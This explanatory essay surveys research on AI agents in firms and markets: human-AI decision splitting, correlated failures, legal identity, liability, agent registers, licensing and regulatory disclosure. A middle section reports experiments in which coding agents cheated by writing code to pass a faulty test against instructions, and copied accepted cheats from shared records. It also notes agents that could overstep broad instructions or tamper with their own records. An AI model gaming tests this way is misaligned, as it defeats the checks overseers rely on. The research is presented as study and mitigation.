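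This calculation assumes that people work equally hard in either position, and they may not. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. If going last halved the share of the agent's errors that the human corrected, to 30%, then 14.75% of invoices would still be wrong. That is hardly better than using the agent alone, and worse than having the human go first at full effort.

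Agarwal and colleagues instead recommend letting the AI system decide alone when it is confident and having people decide the uncertain cases. Showing people the AI's prediction in those uncertain cases added almost nothing. Across the experiment, people gave the predictions too little weight, more because they were overconfident about their own information than because they distrusted the AI.

Hadfield and Koh summarised this experiment differently in two versions of their paper. In September they wrote that leaving everything to the AI beat combinations of human and AI. In December they wrote that letting the AI decide whenever it is confident enough comes close to the best possible policy. The difference matters to a firm deciding whether to keep people for the hard cases. The December summary is the accurate one, since Agarwal and colleagues found both automation and human judgement valuable.

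Evidence from radiology also suggests that combining human judgment with AI predictions is hard. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and two co-authors report that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own observations. But Moehring told MIT IDE, a research group on the digital economy, that this line of work concerns classification algorithms rather than generative AI. An agent that handles a purchase from start to finish makes many linked decisions, and dividing cases between people and the agent works only if the agent can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong.

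A firm and its customers may also differ on what counts as an error. A lender's system might reject many sound borrowers at little cost to the lender, so the order of decisions that is best for the firm may not be best for its customers.

### When copies fail together

Copies of one agent share the same weaknesses, even across firms, whereas human employees have different ones. As with shopping agents, correlated errors don't average out. Suppose 100 suppliers each use an agent that fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, about one supplier is out of action on a typical day and the others can cover for it. If all 100 use the same model and it fails everywhere for the same reason, all of them can deliver on 99 days out of 100 and none can on the other day.

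Hadfield and Koh's example is the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading probably worsened a fall that wiped out about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. It isn't a very close match for copies making the same mistake, because according to their September footnote, the problem was that automated traders had too little capacity to absorb a wave of selling. Economists have models of how failures spread through banks and supply chains, but these usually start from a full description of how each participant behaves, and nobody has one for AI agents.

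Agents can also learn bad behavior from one another. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could be honest and either fail the test or report it, or it could cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test expected.

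Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of everyone's code, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 44% of them cheated.

Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. That comparison may exaggerate the effect, since cheats probably appear first on the problems where cheating is easiest. In a cleaner test, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the record. Going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted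 cheat.

An AI reviewer running on the same model as the workers approved only one of 172 cheats, so copies of a model don't always share a blind spot. But 34% of the workers who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, even though nearly all of those cheats were labelled "rejected". Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and also shows agents a method that works. Seeing the method seems to matter a good deal, since workers cheated even after seeing cheats that had been rejected.

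Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to test how far one agent's cheating would spread. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, and one planted agent in each network always cheated. When honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, but it reached only 12% when they posted warnings about the faulty test. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the cheat they saw was labelled "accepted", compared with 20% if it had no label.

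The habit of cheating didn't always last. In the networks, every agent followed the rule on the next problem. But within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The difference mostly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so restarting agents between tasks might be a simple precaution.

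These were all programming tasks that no honest agent could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates are weak evidence about an ordinary workplace. But the results do complicate the case for very large firms, because agents can learn to cheat from the same shared records they use to improve. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it has passed tests that the agents can't see. A firm could also mix models, since some seem much harder to lead into cheating than others, but copying every improvement to all its agents would then be harder.

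## Identity, liability and regulation for AI agents

A supplier who accepts an order from an AI agent needs to know whom to sue if the payment doesn't arrive. Hadfield and Koh begin their discussion of institutions with this kind of problem. Trade depends on property law, contract law and agency law (the rules for acting on someone else's behalf), and courts can apply these only if they know who acted. People in a village know whom they are trading with, but larger markets needed official identities. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or go to court over a contract. Today a firm has to register with a US state before it can sue or be sued in that state's courts. AI agents have no comparable system. Hadfield and Koh consider holding a person or firm legally responsible for each agent, or holding the agent itself responsible.

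### Making a person or firm answer

If the law required every agent that makes contracts to have a registered owner liable for its actions, a supplier could look up the agent and sue the owner. But courts rarely hold people liable for things they could neither foresee nor prevent. Even strict product liability has exceptions for cases where customers use a product in unforeseeable ways. Similarly, a human representative binds the principal only when acting within the authority that the principal gave or appeared to give.

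Suleyman's instruction to "go make $1 million" sets no such limits. An agent following it might sign a five-year lease on a warehouse or post false claims about a rival's product. The user asked for neither and may have had no reliable way to rule them out. Hadfield and Koh conclude that agents may need new liability rules, which would affect what developers build.

The lease seems the easier case. A shop owner who tells a manager to run the business as he sees fit can't easily disown a lease the manager signs, because a broad instruction gives broad authority. Vague instructions may therefore make users liable for more contracts. Liability for the false claims is harder to decide, because the rival never agreed to deal with the agent and the user may have done nothing careless.

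### Who acted when an agent shopped on Amazon

*Amazon v. Perplexity* shows that courts can struggle to decide who acted even when an agent only does small tasks. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, with an optional assistant that can shop on websites. The browser runs on the user's computer, but the assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

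Before Perplexity released its assistant Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not authorise such products in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law with both criminal and civil penalties, and under a similar California law. A district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity in March 2026, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted it on 4 August.

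The anti-hacking law covers whoever intentionally "accesses" a computer without authorisation. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court reasoned that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers, because only the user's browser communicated with them. The assistant had not accessed them in Perplexity's place either, because the law applies to persons and the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal charges.

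In this early ruling, the judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on these claims. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation, whether it could be liable on other grounds, or whether a developer with more control over its agent would itself be accessing the site. Amazon can also still restrict its customers through its terms of service. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision, but the law professor Eric Goldman asks in a comment on the same page whether Amazon could now sue the users.

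The court's reasoning is harder to apply to agents that are more autonomous. Zefang Wu, in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, points out that agents increasingly run on their providers' servers. The provider's machine then contacts Amazon directly, so the court's main reason no longer applies, although nothing has changed for the shopper. Wu would instead ask whom the agent was acting for. An agent that follows its user's directions would share the user's right to enter, unless the provider used the visit for its own ends. This seems a better test for an agent told to buy a kettle, but it is less useful for one told to make $1 million, because almost anything could count as part of that task.

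MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September. Later that month, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026), Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon also blocked Muse, a Meta assistant that Amazon says does not identify itself while browsing. Registration would let Amazon know that it was dealing with an agent and find out who was responsible for it, but the companies would still disagree about whether Amazon may turn the agent away.

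### Letting the agent answer for itself

Legal personhood, which corporations already have, is the capacity to own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in one's own name. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that the law may come to grant it to AI agents for similar reasons. Tracing every transaction back to the individuals behind a business is expensive, and it can seem unreasonable to hold one of them responsible for another's unforeseeable actions. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) adds that lawmakers could grant the usual rights and duties separately, for example to create a party that can make contracts and face sanctions.

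An agent can't pay more than it owns, which weakens this approach. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm and holds assets of $10,000. A precaution that removes the risk is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 to society. The owner can lose only the agent's assets, so the precaution saves the owner just 0.01 × $10,000 = $100. If it costs $500, the owner will skip it. Compulsory insurance for the full $1,000,000 would help, as long as the insurer can see whether the owner takes the precaution and sets the premium accordingly.

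Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) presents an argument by Claudio Zucca, of the European Investment Bank, that AI makes this problem worse. New AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can split a business among many of them. If one company with $1,000,000 owns 100 agents, each with an independent 1% chance of causing $1,000,000 of harm, there is a 63% chance of at least one accident, and the company should expect to pay about $634,000. If each agent is instead a legal person with $10,000, the total expected payment falls to 100 × 0.01 × $10,000 = $10,000, although total assets are the same.

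Zucca would add up liability across entities under common control, which would undo the split. But many agents run on the same model, so one defect can make them all fail together. If the 100 agents have a 1% chance of all failing at once, even the single company expects to pay only 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000, while the expected harm is still $1,000,000.

Zucca therefore wants developers to be liable for harm from defects in their models and to hold capital to pay for it. Ordinary solvency rules may not be enough, because a firm could meet a 99.5% standard, like the one used in insurance regulation, while holding no capital against a shared failure with a 0.4% chance of happening.

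Some lawmakers are considering personhood. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), writing in the magazine *AI Frontiers*, report that President Javier Milei has proposed it in a bill before Argentina's Congress. Only agents would run the new entities, but people would create and own them, so the arithmetic about limited assets would apply directly unless the law also required enough capital or insurance. Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July 2026 for an "Artificial Intelligence Company".

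Hadfield and her co-authors see some benefit in legal personhood for AI agents, because businesses may be reluctant to deal with an agent they can't sue. But they doubt it is necessary. Existing tort, property and corporate law might be enough, and owners could use an agent with legal personhood to escape liability. They are more sceptical than Hadfield was in her earlier article, where she saw a "reasonable chance" that agents would need to sue and be sued directly.

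Personhood makes the most sense for an agent that has no identifiable owner. Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) describes a proposal in which agents with a principal would carry identification, like a dog's collar, while agents without a principal could incorporate. The latter would need assets or insurance to get access to the open network, and Boddy and his co-authors think some would incorporate voluntarily for that reason. If an ownerless agent incorporated, its victims would have somebody to sue.

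### Two designs for a register

Hadfield's earlier article proposes that legislators require agents to join a public register, much as companies do, so that anyone with a claim could find out where to serve legal papers. Legislators could also require businesses to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, as employers have to check that a new worker is allowed to work in the country.

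If an agent broke the rules or lacked the required training, the government could revoke its registration. Hadfield describes this as a form of off switch. The program could still run, but it would quickly lose most of its economic value because law-abiding businesses would no longer trade with it.

The August proposal, which came out of a workshop with 25 participants, works more like a licence plate. A principal registers an agent with a third-party registry and receives a pseudonymous identifier for it. Sellers can see the identifier but not the principal's name. The registry also keeps a profile of the agent's underlying model, its past tests, its principal and what it is allowed to do.

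A seller can ignore the agent's identifier, confirm only that it exists, or ask for parts of the profile. If the agent causes harm, the victim can use legal process to find out who is behind it. Hadfield and her co-authors say this needs no new law or government body, because companies could start with existing technical standards.

Both designs let a victim trace a registered agent, but revoking an agent's registration is a weak way to stop it if checks are optional. A company that rents out computers and is paid in advance has little reason to check whether a customer is an agent that has lost its registration for fraud. Skipping the check saves the company a little trouble, while the agent's next victim bears the loss. Hadfield warns in an earlier article that private registers can manage relations only between their members and the parties to a transaction, so a stranger harmed by an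 agent needs a public register.

The voluntary design could start sooner than public registration, and it would not let rivals look up which agents a firm uses. It is probably enough for small purchases. But Hadfield and her co-authors suggest stricter requirements for agents that open bank accounts, rent AI chips or synthesise biological materials. Somebody has to enforce those requirements, so a system without new law looks like a first step rather than a replacement for public registration.

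### Records and clean slates

A lasting identity also allows sellers to remember how an agent behaved. Say cheating gains the agent's owner 10 now, but the bad record costs 2 in every later period. With a discount factor of 0.9, income one period away is worth 90% as much as income today, so the future loss is worth

2 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 2 × 0.9 / 0.1 = 18

and honesty pays. But if the owner can drop the old identity and get a clean one for 3, cheating leaves a profit of 7.

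Honesty is again more profitable than cheating if a new identity costs more than 10, or if sellers distrust newcomers. If sellers treated every new agent like a known cheat for its first five periods, starting again would cost about 10.4 in total, but honest newcomers would lose the same amount.

AI agents make it easier to escape a past record because people can clone them, split them into separate versions or merge them. Hadfield and her co-authors therefore want identifiers that track an agent's ancestry. Attaching the record to the principal would be simpler, since nobody can clone a person. But a principal can also be a company, and if new companies are cheap to form, people can escape a company's record by starting another one.

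Pseudonyms can also hide repeated cheating. The August proposal uses "pairwise" identifiers, which in identity systems usually means that each partner sees a different identifier for the same agent. Two sellers then couldn't tell that the same agent had cheated them both without the registry's help.

Agents might also tamper with their records. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 model by Pei in which players can manipulate their own records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down if the players are long-lived, but can sometimes survive if they are "medium-lived". This is a concern for AI agents because they could in principle run indefinitely.

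Perfect, permanent records also have drawbacks. Buyers may all choose the same few agents with long, favourable histories, and one accidental breach might put an agent on a permanent blacklist. Hadfield and Koh leave open how much a record should contain and how long it should last. Pei's result suggests that making records hard to falsify should come first.

### Licences and competing regulators

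Registration mostly helps after something goes wrong, so governments may also want to keep some agents out of certain markets from the start. Hadfield and Koh suggest a digital version of occupational licensing, in which agents working in law, finance or critical infrastructure would need specialised training. Some might have to trade only on approved platforms, where others could monitor them.

Knowing what to require is difficult. Drug regulators can rely on the established science of clinical trials, but Hadfield describes current methods of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, as largely ad hoc and constantly shifting.

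Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose regulatory markets. The government sets an outcome, for example that self-driving cars must have fewer accidents than human drivers. It licenses several private regulators, each of which works out what a carmaker must do to reach that outcome. Every carmaker must sign up with one of them and meet its requirements. The government checks whether the regulators achieve the outcome, and can suspend or revoke their licences if they don't.

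The model resembles the way FINRA, a private body, regulates American securities brokers under government supervision, except that FINRA has no competitors. Hadfield expects competition to attract investment in better and cheaper ways of testing AI systems.

One worry is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Hadfield replies that a regulator that loses its licence loses all its business. That threat deters leniency only if the government is likely enough to notice it. If leniency brings in an extra $5 million a year and the licence is worth $50 million, the yearly chance of losing the licence must be above 10%.

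That seems achievable for car accidents, which happen often enough to count. But Hadfield also gives the example of a rule that AI models must not make it easier to develop biological weapons. A private regulator could do this job badly for years before anyone noticed. To catch the failure earlier, the government would have to judge the quality of the tests, which takes much of the expertise that the scheme assumes the government lacks.

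AI developers already accept a weaker form of outside scrutiny. As Hadfield notes, they hire independent firms to red-team their systems, alongside their own tests. Because the companies choose and pay these testers, the testers have the same incentive to be lenient as private regulators. In a regulatory market, the testers would also need a government licence, which they could lose.

### What regulators may see

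Hadfield and Koh argue that regulators will need access to information that AI companies now protect as trade secrets. A government laboratory can buy a car and crash it, but training its own copy of a leading AI model would cost too much. Testing the finished model from outside reveals only part of what regulators need to know. For instance, outsiders can send a chatbot test messages to find out whether it encourages self-harm. But Hadfield notes that they can't see how often real users send similar messages or which filters affect the replies, and they can't easily tell whether the company has since changed the model.

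The contrast between AI and other industries is less clear than Hadfield and Koh first suggest. They write that regulators don't need access to drug makers' internal processes because they can test the final products, but a few sentences later they mention that drug makers must let inspectors into their plants. Their better argument is that drug inspectors check compliance with existing rules, so the government knows what it needs to see, whereas with AI, governments need the information to decide whether to make rules at all.

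In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a register of the most advanced AI models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how much computing power and data they used, where the data came from, what tests they ran and what risks they know of. They would not have to pass any test. This fits the argument about timing, because the government could collect some of the information it needs without assuming what the rules should be.

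Government access to companies' discoveries could discourage investment, since companies invest partly because they can keep those discoveries to themselves, and a leak could give them to a rival. Hadfield and Koh admit that economists understand the trade-offs of trade secrecy less well than those of patents. Companies might also slant their disclosures, much as banks game the stress tests that measure whether they could survive a crisis. The 2023 proposal includes penalties for incomplete or fraudulent disclosure, but a government that never inspects companies would seldom know when to impose them.
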